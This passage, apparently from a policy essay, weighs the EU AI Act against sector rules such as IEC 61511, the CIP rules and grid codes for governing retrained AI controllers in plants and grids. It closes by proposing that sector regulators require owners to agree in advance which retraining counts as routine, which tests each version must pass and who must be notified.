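Supporters of AI-specific law can point to changes that sector rules miss. Under IEC 61511, the CIP rules and the European grid code, an owner can argue that retraining a policy doesn't trigger a formal review. Those rules were reasonable when a system's behaviour changed only if an engineer changed it. The AI Act focuses on the change in behaviour itself and gives suppliers a way to plan for it. A general law also places one set of duties, instead of three, on a company that sells the same software to data centres, gas plants and heating networks.

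The argument for sector law is that judging a hazard requires knowledge of the process. A regulator who knows distillation columns can judge whether a level swing is a nuisance or the start of a fire, and a general AI authority usually can't. The AI Act's scope supports this argument. It covers a gas treatment plant but not a refinery next door, and it can exclude a controller because the plant depends on it. The Omnibus also moves machinery towards sector law and lets the Commission switch off AI Act requirements where product law protects people equally well.

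Sector law seems better suited than the AI Act to most of these controllers, because the evidence an owner needs depends on how quickly the plant changes, what the fallback can do and what happens if both the controller and the fallback fail. But sector law still needs the AI Act's approach to system changes. A safety, grid or chemical regulator could require the owner to agree in advance which retraining is routine, which tests each version must pass and who must be notified, without first deciding whether a policy is software, data or a component.
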